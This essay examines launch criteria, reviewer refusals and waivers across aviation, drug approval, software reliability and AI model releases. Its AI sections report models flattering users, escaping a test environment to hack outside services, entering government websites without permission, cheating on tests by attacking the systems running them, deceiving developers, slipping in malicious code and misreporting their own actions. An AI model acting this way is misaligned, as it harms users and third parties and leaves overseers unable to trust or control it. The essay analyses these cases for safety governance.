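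The reviewer should decide which row a change belongs to, and pick the stricter one if she is unsure. Engineers are usually right when they believe a change is harmless, but a team that wants to launch on Friday is badly placed to judge. A change made in response to a failed test has to count as the one retry the criteria sheet allows.

Suppose the company freezes Plover 4 on Monday 1 March 2027 and expects complete results on Friday 12 March. The reviewer then has ten working days, so the earliest launch date is Monday 29 March. If the results arrive three working days late, on 17 March, the earliest date moves to Thursday 1 April without a meeting. If engineers then retrain the model on 24 March to fix a small bug, both tests and the ten days start again, so they will probably leave the bug for the next release.

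## Allowing exceptions without giving up the veto

Airlines have had written criteria for abandoning a landing for more than 20 years, but pilots rarely abandon one when the criteria require it. On a *stable approach*, an aircraft is on the correct path at the correct speed, with its flaps and wheels set, steady thrust and a moderate rate of descent. If it isn't stable by a set height, usually 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, the crew must climb away and try again, which is called a *go-around*. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, reported that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue about 97% of those to a landing.

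The rule addresses a real danger. In a 16-year study that Blajev and Curtis cite, 48% of the aircraft that ran off a runway while landing had made an unstable approach. If 4% of approaches are unstable, an aircraft is more than 20 times as likely to run off the runway after an unstable approach as after a stable one, although bad weather can contribute to both unstable approaches and running off the runway.

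A captain both judges whether a landing is safe and decides whether to land, so we can't infer from these figures how well a separate reviewer's veto would work. But pilots ignore the criterion almost every time, even though it has a number, a trigger and a stated consequence.

### Why pilots land anyway

Blajev and Curtis surveyed 2,340 pilots. Some had recently gone around from one unstable approach and landed from another, and the researchers chose at random which event each of them would recall. On a six-point scale, those recalling a go-around rated the risk of the instability 4.20 on average, and those recalling a landing rated it 2.36. Across the survey, 56% of the pilots describing a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who had landed. The pilots who landed also tended to think their company's criteria were unrealistic, and fewer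 than half believed the company would reprimand them.

Memory may exaggerate these differences, because a pilot who landed safely has reason to remember the approach as manageable. Still, many regretted landing. When asked whether they should have decided differently, pilots who had landed averaged 4.15 out of six, compared with 1.43 for those who had gone around.

Schedule pressure mattered less than one might expect. On a four-point scale, pilots rated the influence of commercial pressures such as passengers' connections at an average of 1.60 among those who landed and 1.43 among those who went around. Direct pressure from the company made no measurable difference. Removing the deadline alone would probably not have made these pilots follow the rule.

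Most of the pilots' managers didn't know how often pilots broke the rule. Of 128 managers in a second survey, 54 estimated their airline's compliance, and their average guess was 34%. Some airlines had also set their flight-data software to report an approach only if it broke more than one criterion, although the rule required a go-around for a single breach. Pilots could reasonably conclude that nobody minded a single breach. A couple of airlines told the researchers off the record that their compliance was close to 100%, so the usual rate may not be inevitable.

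There is little sign of improvement since then. *Go Around Decision-Making & Execution Project* (Smith, 2018) reported the same statistics at more than ten other airlines. In August 2026, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warned that the number of such landings was rising, but gave no compliance rate. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a column in the aviation trade press, still put the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around at 3% to 5%, though that figure may rest on older data.

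### A rule that pilots might accept

Blajev and Curtis proposed moving the compulsory decision to a lower height. At 1,000 feet the crew would check the flaps and wheels, and at 500 feet the aircraft should be stable. If it wasn't, the pilots could keep correcting as long as they could still meet the next target. If the aircraft was still unstable at 300 feet, they would have to go around. Even an aircraft with idle engines, sinking at twice the normal rate, would lose only about 200 feet in the eight seconds its engines might need to respond. Researchers at NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended the same three steps.

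The main reason for the change is that go-arounds can be dangerous too. AIN's *FSF Study Recommends New Go-around SOPs* (2016) reported an estimate that full compliance with the existing rule would lead to 330 airline go-arounds a day. Pilots told Blajev and Curtis that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. At that rate, there would be about 33 such outcomes a day.

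The British regulator is more sceptical of low gates. It warned that lowering the gate for visual approaches may produce a rushed approach, with less time to go around. Pilots could also start to treat 300 feet as the target, much as Liang's students treated a minimum market share as a goal.

Another of Blajev and Curtis's suggestions is more useful for other kinds of launch. Suppose an airline requires a go-around if the wheels haven't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. The crew could extend this to ten seconds on a dry runway that exceeded the required length by a set percentage, if they all agreed before the descent. The exception has its own limit, it depends on the conditions that make it safe, and the crew has to claim it before the plane is floating above the runway.

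The British regulator lets the captain continue an unstable approach, but expects the reason to be a "specific, identifiable hazard", such as a fault in the aircraft, that makes going around the greater risk. Commercial pressure, the schedule and a pilot's unease about going around don't count as valid reasons.

### Leaders who decided the standard was met

A pilot who continues an unstable landing approach is usually breaking a clear rule. If launch criteria are worded more loosely, a senior official can proceed by deciding that the launch complies.

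In 2016 the FDA considered eteplirsen, a Sarepta Therapeutics drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this inherited disease lack a protein called dystrophin. Without it their muscles waste away, and many die as young men. The drug makes muscle cells produce a shortened version of the protein. Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA may approve such a drug based on its effect on a laboratory measurement if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial.

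*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, a memorandum by the FDA's acting chief scientist (Borio, 2016), reports that the most carefully supervised measurements came from about a dozen patients, whose dystrophin rose by around 0.3% of the normal level after 48 weeks. Ellis Unger, who headed the office handling the application, thought patients would need at least 10%, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. The neurology, statistics and clinical pharmacology teams also found that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective, and outside advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, according to RAPS's *Sarepta Wins Controversial FDA Approval* (2016).

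Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. She rejected any 10% minimum and concluded that the drug clearly raised dystrophin in some patients and that this increase was reasonably likely to help them. She also warned that Sarepta would run short of money without approval, and BioPharma Dive reported that this worried members of the board that handles scientific disputes.

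Unger filed a 27-page appeal (*Agency Scientific Dispute*, 2016). The dispute board could check only whether the drug centre had considered the evidence and given him a hearing. It found that the centre had done both, but urged Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner, to have the science itself reviewed. Califf instead deferred to Woodcock, saying he had no expertise beyond that of the people already involved. He also found that she had not given in to pressure from patients or the press. Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath* adds that he didn't want a political appointee interfering in a drug approval.

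His restraint is defensible, but it left nobody above Woodcock to judge whether the drug met the standard. Nobody had set a threshold in advance either. Unger's 10%, like Thiokol's 53°F, was a specialist's judgement about the case that a superior could replace with her own.

The FDA also had no waiver to offer. It couldn't lawfully approve the drug while admitting that the evidence fell short, so anyone who wanted these boys to have it had to conclude that the evidence met the standard. Unlike an open exception, that conclusion affects later applications. In 2019 the agency approved golodirsen, a similar drug from Sarepta, after it raised dystrophin to about 1% of normal, still a tenth of what Unger thought necessary.

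Later evidence has not settled the argument over eteplirsen. European regulators refused the drug in 2018, and the trial meant to confirm its benefit ran years late. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that a trial of golodirsen and another sister drug had missed its main goal.

### The same disease again

In 2023 Peter Marks, who had defended the two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines, was in charge of the FDA's decision on Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne. Staff reviewers doubted that the protein the therapy produced would predict a benefit. Marks overruled them and granted accelerated approval for four- and five-year-old boys who could walk.

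That autumn a trial in 125 boys missed its main measure of movement. Marks overruled reviewers again in June 2024 and extended approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. He relied on secondary measures, such as how quickly boys stood up from the floor, and on how severe the disease is. In 2025 two teenagers who couldn't walk died of liver failure after treatment. That November the FDA withdrew approval for patients who couldn't walk and added its strongest warning to the label.

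The reviewers had mainly objected that the therapy might not work, so the deaths don't prove them right on that point. But patients who couldn't walk were the group with the least evidence of benefit, and a narrower exception would have excluded them from the start.

### Overruled specialists at the FAA

FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts in two disputes over Boeing aircraft. Congressional investigators concluded that they did so "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

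In one dispute over the 737 MAX, specialists feared that fragments from an engine breaking apart could cut the rudder cables and leave the pilots unable to control the rudder. FAA rules require manufacturers to minimise the danger from such engine failures. Boeing pointed to the 737's long service record. Managers accepted that a redesign would be impractical so late in the programme.

In the other case, Boeing had removed copper foil that protected part of the 787's wing from lightning. FAA specialists thought the new design no longer met the rules for preventing a fuel explosion. Boeing appealed, arguing that the wing's remaining layers of protection were enough, and FAA managers overruled the specialists. Boeing had already built about 40 aircraft without the foil, so the managers were in much the same position as Kydland and Prescott's government once people have built on the flood plain.

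The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote, notes that Boeing and the FAA both defended the MAX as compliant with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice within five months, the regulations were at fault. Those crashes killed 346 people, but they involved flight-control software, not rudder cables or lightning. No known accident has resulted from either override. This only weakly supports the managers, because the specialists were worried about rare events that might take decades to occur.

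### Google's budget for failure

Software companies can agree beforehand how much failure to allow. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which describes how Google runs its online services, argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target for nearly everything except things like pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. If the target is 99.9%, the remaining 0.1% is an *error budget*, which developers can use for risky releases.

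Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, applies this to an invented online game. A 0.1% budget allows about 40 minutes of complete failure in four weeks, or 1,000 errors per million requests. If the service has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its target. The only exceptions are security fixes and problems so urgent that everyone must drop other work. If people disagree about the budget calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

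The freeze can last for weeks. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, imagine a 99.9% service that spends half its four-week budget of about 40 minutes on routine background errors. A 30-minute outage would then bring the four-week total to about 50 minutes. Even if the engineers eliminated every background error the next day, it would take about two weeks for enough old errors to drop out of the calculation to bring the total below 40. If the background errors continued, the freeze would last the full four weeks.

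Google Cloud (2018) concedes that a month-long freeze after one bad day may not be acceptable in practice, and says the team should at least release far less often. This is realistic, but managers can argue about what counts as "far less often" in a way they can't with a complete halt.

The permitted exceptions are well chosen because they cover releases that reduce harm, so a product manager can't get an exception by showing how much a new feature is worth. Thurgood's policy also applies the freeze regardless of what caused the failure. If a company-wide network fault used up the budget, the team may keep developing new features but still can't release them.

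Thurgood's document is a template, so it shows how to design a freeze but provides no evidence that teams obey one. The method also suits harms that are small, frequent and easy to measure. Forty minutes without a game does little lasting damage, but nobody could sensibly accept a set number of crewed rocket explosions each year. The chief technology officer may also want the release as much as the developers do, so someone with less to gain should settle disputes over anything more dangerous.

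### What a waiver should contain

Most launches need a waiver procedure that can handle a single unusual case. Suppose Plover 4, the invented assistant, falls in the grey zone on its hidden-instructions test. While the second stage is running, attackers start using a security hole in Plover 3 that only the new version closes. Keeping Plover 3 in use is now dangerous too, so the company could write a waiver like this one.

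| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion waived | Plover 4 must pass the hidden-instructions test before release |
| Position now | 150 failures against Plover 3's 138 after the first stage; second stage unfinished |
| Reason | Attackers are reading customers' files through Plover 3, and a separate repair would take a month |
| Reviewer's position | She still refuses; her full statement follows |
| Compensating measure | Plover 4 cannot open email until it passes |
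| Signatures | The chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee |
| Expiry | Noon on Monday 5 April 2027; if Plover 4 has not passed, it goes offline |
| Who hears the same day | The reviewer, the whole safety committee and all customers |
| Earlier waivers of this criterion | None in the past 12 months; a second would need a vote of the full board |

To fill in the first two entries, the company has to admit that the assistant hasn't met the criterion. If the chief executive could instead write that 150 failures are close enough to 138, she would be doing what Woodcock did with "reasonably likely", and the test would be weaker for Plover 5.

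The reason for an exception should be a danger that waiting would create or prolong, as the British aviation regulator requires of captains. A date promised to customers doesn't qualify. Drafters can list the acceptable kinds of reason beforehand, as Thurgood does with security fixes.

A waiver lets a launch go ahead without the reviewer's agreement while the refusal stays on the record, which removes one reason to pressure the reviewer. Thiokol's engineers were under pressure because NASA would not fly without the company's approval, so the launch could go ahead only if somebody changed the recommendation.

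A compensating measure has to reduce the hazard that the criterion covers. Plover's measure nearly eliminates it, because an assistant that can't open email can't obey instructions hidden in an email. A promise to hire more support staff would be welcome but wouldn't prevent attacks.

Both the chief executive and the committee's chair sign an exception because the chair, unlike the chief executive, has no deadline to meet. The official who signed for HealthCare.gov had one. The signers should also be named individuals whom an investigator could later question.

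Without an expiry date, a temporary exception tends to become the new rule. Eteplirsen's approval required a confirmatory trial as a compensating measure, but the approval didn't lapse when the trial ran late. Plover 4 goes offline unless someone acts, so delay works against the people who asked for the exception.

### When waivers become routine

Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint for six flights in a row, and each safe landing made the next waiver look more reasonable. The British aviation regulator describes the same problem with unstable approaches. Most end uneventfully, which crews and companies can misread "as evidence that the margin was acceptable".

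Six uneventful launches are very little evidence of safety. If each had a 2% chance of disaster, all six would still go well 89% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence, six successes rule out only failure rates above 39%. Managers who grant a seventh waiver because the first six launches went well are relying on a sample that would probably not have revealed a 2% risk.

Teams that expect a waiver have less reason to finish their tests, and reviewers have less reason to prepare careful refusals. The criterion stays in the manual, but in practice it only adds a form to fill in before launch.

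The right counts can reveal this early. Suppose a company launches 40 products in a year, ten of them meet a refusal criterion, and eight of those ten launch on waivers. A report that 20% of launches needed a waiver sounds healthy. The more useful figure is that 80% of triggered criteria failed to stop a launch. The 97% for unstable approaches is a figure of this kind. An organisation should also count:

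- launches that met a refusal criterion and went ahead with no waiver at all
- repeat waivers of the same criterion within a year
- waivers that somebody extended past their expiry date
- requests that the signers turned down
- refusals that the reviewer withdrew without new evidence

Someone outside the project has to detect the triggers, or the first of these counts will always be zero. The airlines that recorded only multiple breaches had flight data on every landing and still missed many of the cases their own rule covered. Outsiders could count some of the disputes between FDA leaders and reviewers because the agency publishes its review files for approved drugs. Cases where a leader blocked a drug that reviewers liked would be harder to find.

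A high waiver rate may be the fault of the people or of the criterion. One check is to compare outcomes after waivers with outcomes after launches that met the criterion. In aviation, the British regulator's data for 2024 and 2025 indicate that continuing an unstable approach makes a hard landing, a tail strike or another adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. The criterion for a stable approach, which many pilots consider too strict, evidently does identify riskier approaches, even if it also catches many harmless ones.

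With a cap on repeated waivers, the second waiver of the same criterion in a year could, for example, be the last until the project met the criterion or an independent body changed it. The cap should apply to the criterion rather than the product, because otherwise each new version would start with a clean record.

### Launches that ought to go ahead

Managers may object that the paperwork will stop good launches as well as bad ones. In the escape-clause model, a high enough burden would do so. Some overrides have also turned out well or done no known harm. STS-121 landed safely after Griffin overruled his chief engineer and head of safety, and hackers are not known to have stolen personal data from HealthCare.gov in its first year.

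In both cases, though, the decision owner had to sign or defend the override, and that burden didn't stop the launch. It may have stopped other launches, but deterred overrides leave no record, so no one can say how many of those launches would have been worthwhile. This uncertainty is a good reason to put the burden on the signers and keep the procedure fast. The Plover waiver needs two signatures and a page of text, which a company can manage in an afternoon if the emergency is real.

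Eteplirsen is a harder case because delay might have done irreversible harm. Boys with Duchenne lose muscle that they can't regain, so if the drug works, some of them would have lost years of movement while waiting for a better trial. If it doesn't, families have gone through weekly infusions for nothing. Woodcock and Unger knew the same facts but disagreed about both the dystrophin evidence and which mistake was worse.

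An approval that lapsed automatically might have satisfied both of them. Sarepta would have had a strong reason to finish its trial on time, and patients could have had the drug meanwhile. But on the expiry date, the FDA would have had to take the drug away from boys whose parents believed it was working, and the pressure to extend the approval would probably have been worse than the pressure to grant it in 2016. By contrast, a company can switch Plover 4 off at noon on a Monday. When withdrawing a product would be as painful as withdrawing the drug, an expiry date offers much less protection, and the signers should demand stronger evidence before they grant the waiver.

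## Refusals and overrides in AI model launches

An AI company can usually withdraw a model more easily than the FDA can withdraw a drug. OpenAI withdrew one in about a day in April 2025. A wrong approval may therefore do less lasting harm, but managers may also be more willing to launch first and look for problems later. The table covers the launches with the fullest public record. Companies rarely disclose who objected, so "not known" doesn't mean everyone agreed.

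| Launch | Written criterion beforehand | Who objected | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Approval by a joint safety board | Nobody had asked the board | Microsoft | The test went ahead |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Limits on catastrophic risk | Safety staff, over the time for testing | OpenAI's leaders | Launched on schedule |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None for flattery | Some expert testers | OpenAI, no person named | Launched, then withdrawn |
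| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A threshold for help with weapons | Not known | Anthropic's executives | Launched with stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, July 2025 | None cited | Not known | Sam Altman announced it | Delayed until August |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No number known | Not known | Anthropic, no person named | Restricted to selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The "Critical" threshold for hacking | OpenAI's evaluators raised the alarm | OpenAI, no person named | Delayed, then released with more safeguards |
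| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests, but no published limit | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, no person named | Cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | The Critical threshold again | Not known | OpenAI, no person named | Released |

### Reviews that people skipped or rushed

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve risky releases. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. The New York Times reported that Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The board's power to refuse a launch made no difference in India because nobody had submitted the test for review. According to The Wall Street Journal, Sam Altman also told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had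 approved only one.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had already published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which barred the release of models whose remaining risk of catastrophe was too high. Employees told The Washington Post that the company's leaders had set the date and invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. The testers had about a week. One employee said they "basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied that it had cut no corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It rated the model below the level that would have blocked release, and no catastrophe followed. The rating may well have been right, but with only a week of testing, the criterion was unlikely to block the launch.

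In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness, thought automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests save time, but they find only problems that somebody has written a test for.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and is unusually frank about the launch decision.

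Engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before release, the model went through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, though it had used them more to track progress than to block launches. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the written description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy.

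Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because the users in the trial liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

The experts' concern about GPT-4o carried less weight because it rested on a feeling, while the case for launch rested on numbers. Those numbers were also poor evidence about sycophancy. A trial that counts thumbs-up ratings can hardly detect too much flattery, since people who enjoy flattery also give a thumbs-up, and engineers had already trained the model on those ratings. A written criterion for sycophancy would have given the experts a test result to cite. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance,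 but it had not yet turned that work into a release test, so enforcing the existing criteria more strictly would not have helped.

The problem was obvious by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials looked good.

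The new tests can become refusal criteria if someone attaches a limit and a consequence to them. The promise about qualitative signals is weaker. An uneasy tester can quote it, but it doesn't specify who may refuse a launch, and a manager can still conclude that the unease isn't serious enough.

### Precautions in 2025 and early 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had with earlier models, so it launched Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards. Uncertainty was enough to trigger this criterion, but the criterion added safeguards and did not block the launch.

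Two months later Altman postponed OpenAI's first downloadable model in years, which was due the following week. He wanted more safety tests and could not say how long they would take. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him explaining that once people have a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model in August.

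Altman cited no criterion and didn't need one, because as chief executive he could delay the launch on his own judgement. Nobody above him was pressing for the original date either. We can therefore infer little from his delay about what would have happened if a safety reviewer had asked for it and he had disagreed.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Two months later the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic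 does not appear to have applied a numerical threshold set in advance in either case.

Google also restricts Flash Cyber, a model for security work, to defenders it has vetted. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group, concludes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google independently decided to keep their strongest hacking tools off the open market. The decisions were probably not fully independent, because Google and OpenAI could see what Anthropic had done. Once one company has restricted a product and kept its customers, a reviewer elsewhere can ask for the same restriction without sounding extreme.

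Managers accept a restricted release much more easily than a refusal because the company can still announce a launch and serve some customers. The restriction also means far fewer people can misuse the product. Waymo uses the same approach when it opens a driverless taxi service in one city first.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts the world's largest collection of AI models, and four other services. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework.

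The Critical level is one step above High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, and a model reaches Critical by meeting either one. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks that use them. The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only the goal.

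The definition of the Critical level describes the hazard clearly but leaves the threshold vague. OpenAI did not define how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a system has to be, so a manager who wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued over both for weeks. OpenAI acted before settling those questions because it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The definition does not cover doubtful cases, so this was partly a choice, and it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to carry on as before.

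OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI therefore stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It announced this the next day and told the White House.

Much of what OpenAI did that summer had a different cause, though reporters often conflated the two. Readers can roughly separate them using the company's own posts.

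| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Halt to research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the newest models | Hugging Face |
| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the stricter security rules | Critical threshold |
| Monitoring of Astra whenever it uses tools, including outside training and testing | Critical threshold |
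| Hold on the largest training run, until 28 August | Both |
| Delay to parts of Astra's release | Mostly the threshold |

The two-week pause is the hardest case to classify. On 18 August OpenAI gave both problems as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to secure its training systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that company representatives had also told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Most likely, the incident started the pause and the Astra finding made it harder to go back to the old arrangements.

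If so, an accident caused the most dramatic measure of the summer, and a written criterion caused several less visible ones. The threshold had not prevented the accident. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had never rated an earlier model Critical, so its models had harmed outsiders at a level of ability that the framework treated as less dangerous. The written limit, like the one on propellant temperature the night before Challenger flew, measured something relevant but not what failed. The models had done things nobody had authorised, and a limit on capability doesn't measure that.

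OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the model runs it covers. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to stop the activity if they can't. This is a better refusal criterion than the Critical threshold because it has a short deadline, and uncertainty at the end of it leads to a stop.

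### Releasing a Critical model

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. It had also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a secure operating system.

In the same post, OpenAI said its safeguards now "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It gave the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It opened the rest to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying subscribers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company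 acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by people defending their systems.

Some of the evidence for the safeguards was strong. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one in twelve for separate filters to catch. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises with a tempting way to cheat, by attacking the systems that ran the test. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

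OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many of those tests there were. If there were 100, a perfect record would still be compatible with a true cheating rate of almost 3%. More importantly, OpenAI had not published a figure beforehand to define "sufficiently", so nobody outside the company can tell whether 91.5% was a pass because it exceeded a limit or because it was much better than 59%.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes examples, such as inventing identities to deceive software developers and slipping malicious code into public projects. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets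 that it had described as real. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best does what people intend. Both findings could be true because the tests were different, but the disagreement matters for the release because OpenAI met the criterion through its own judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* described the August slowdown as the framework "biting" and said the real test would be whether it held under commercial pressure. Astra wasn't much of a test, because OpenAI had not announced a release date in August and so had no advertised launch to cancel. Outsiders also can't work out how many days the company lost.

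### The model that missed the bar

OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models in the week before its annual developer conference, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. On Monday 28 September, the day before the conference, it confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump on the day of the conference (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

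*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, 2026), gives the fullest account. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

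The two faults make each other worse. If an assistant deletes the wrong folder and says so, its user can restore the files, but if it reports that everything went well, she may not find out until the backup has expired.

OpenAI's decision seems to have been a judgement, although Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" could suggest a numerical threshold. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a longer statement in which Jain said OpenAI has to find "the right line" between a model that stays within its instructions and one that gives up lazily at the first obstacle. OpenAI would not usually have to look for that line if it were applying a fixed limit.

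OpenAI could have set such a limit. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety document for the predecessor, has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. OpenAI therefore had a named reference model and existing tests, which are most of what a non-inferiority criterion needs. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it had not set a margin or a number of runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had also introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation for Astra, but as a condition for using the model inside the company.

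Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two faults. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he said "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

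OpenAI most likely compared GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 and judged its decline on two measures too large, though an unpublished limit may have existed. Either way, the GPT-4o affair contributed to the refusal, because the company had promised in 2025 that deception could block a launch. The testers in April 2025 had an impression but no measurement, whereas by September 2026 the researchers had test results, which outweighed the model's better performance on other tasks.

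It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but OpenAI has not said whether she had the power to refuse, whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, or whether Altman had wanted to launch. The Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the company's leadership, but its thresholds cover dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI research, not honesty towards users. The researchers' objection may have stood because nobody senior opposed it.

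OpenAI also had less to lose by not launching than the timing suggests. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, so customers already had a new flagship model. Releasing an assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports what it has done would have been hard to defend after a summer of incidents and the day before a White House meeting. In the escape-clause model's terms, the benefit of launching was modest and the audience was large.

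Jackson gives reasons to think the decision still hurt OpenAI. Some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models, and the company had to drop a product just before the event where it would normally have shown it off. He doubts the cancellation was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that a private company should not be the one to make it, since its competitors may choose differently.

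### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1. It had said it would build later versions on the same base model while working on the faults. It rated both models Critical for hacking and rated Astra High for the ability to improve AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A Critical rating therefore determines which safeguards a model needs but does not block its release.

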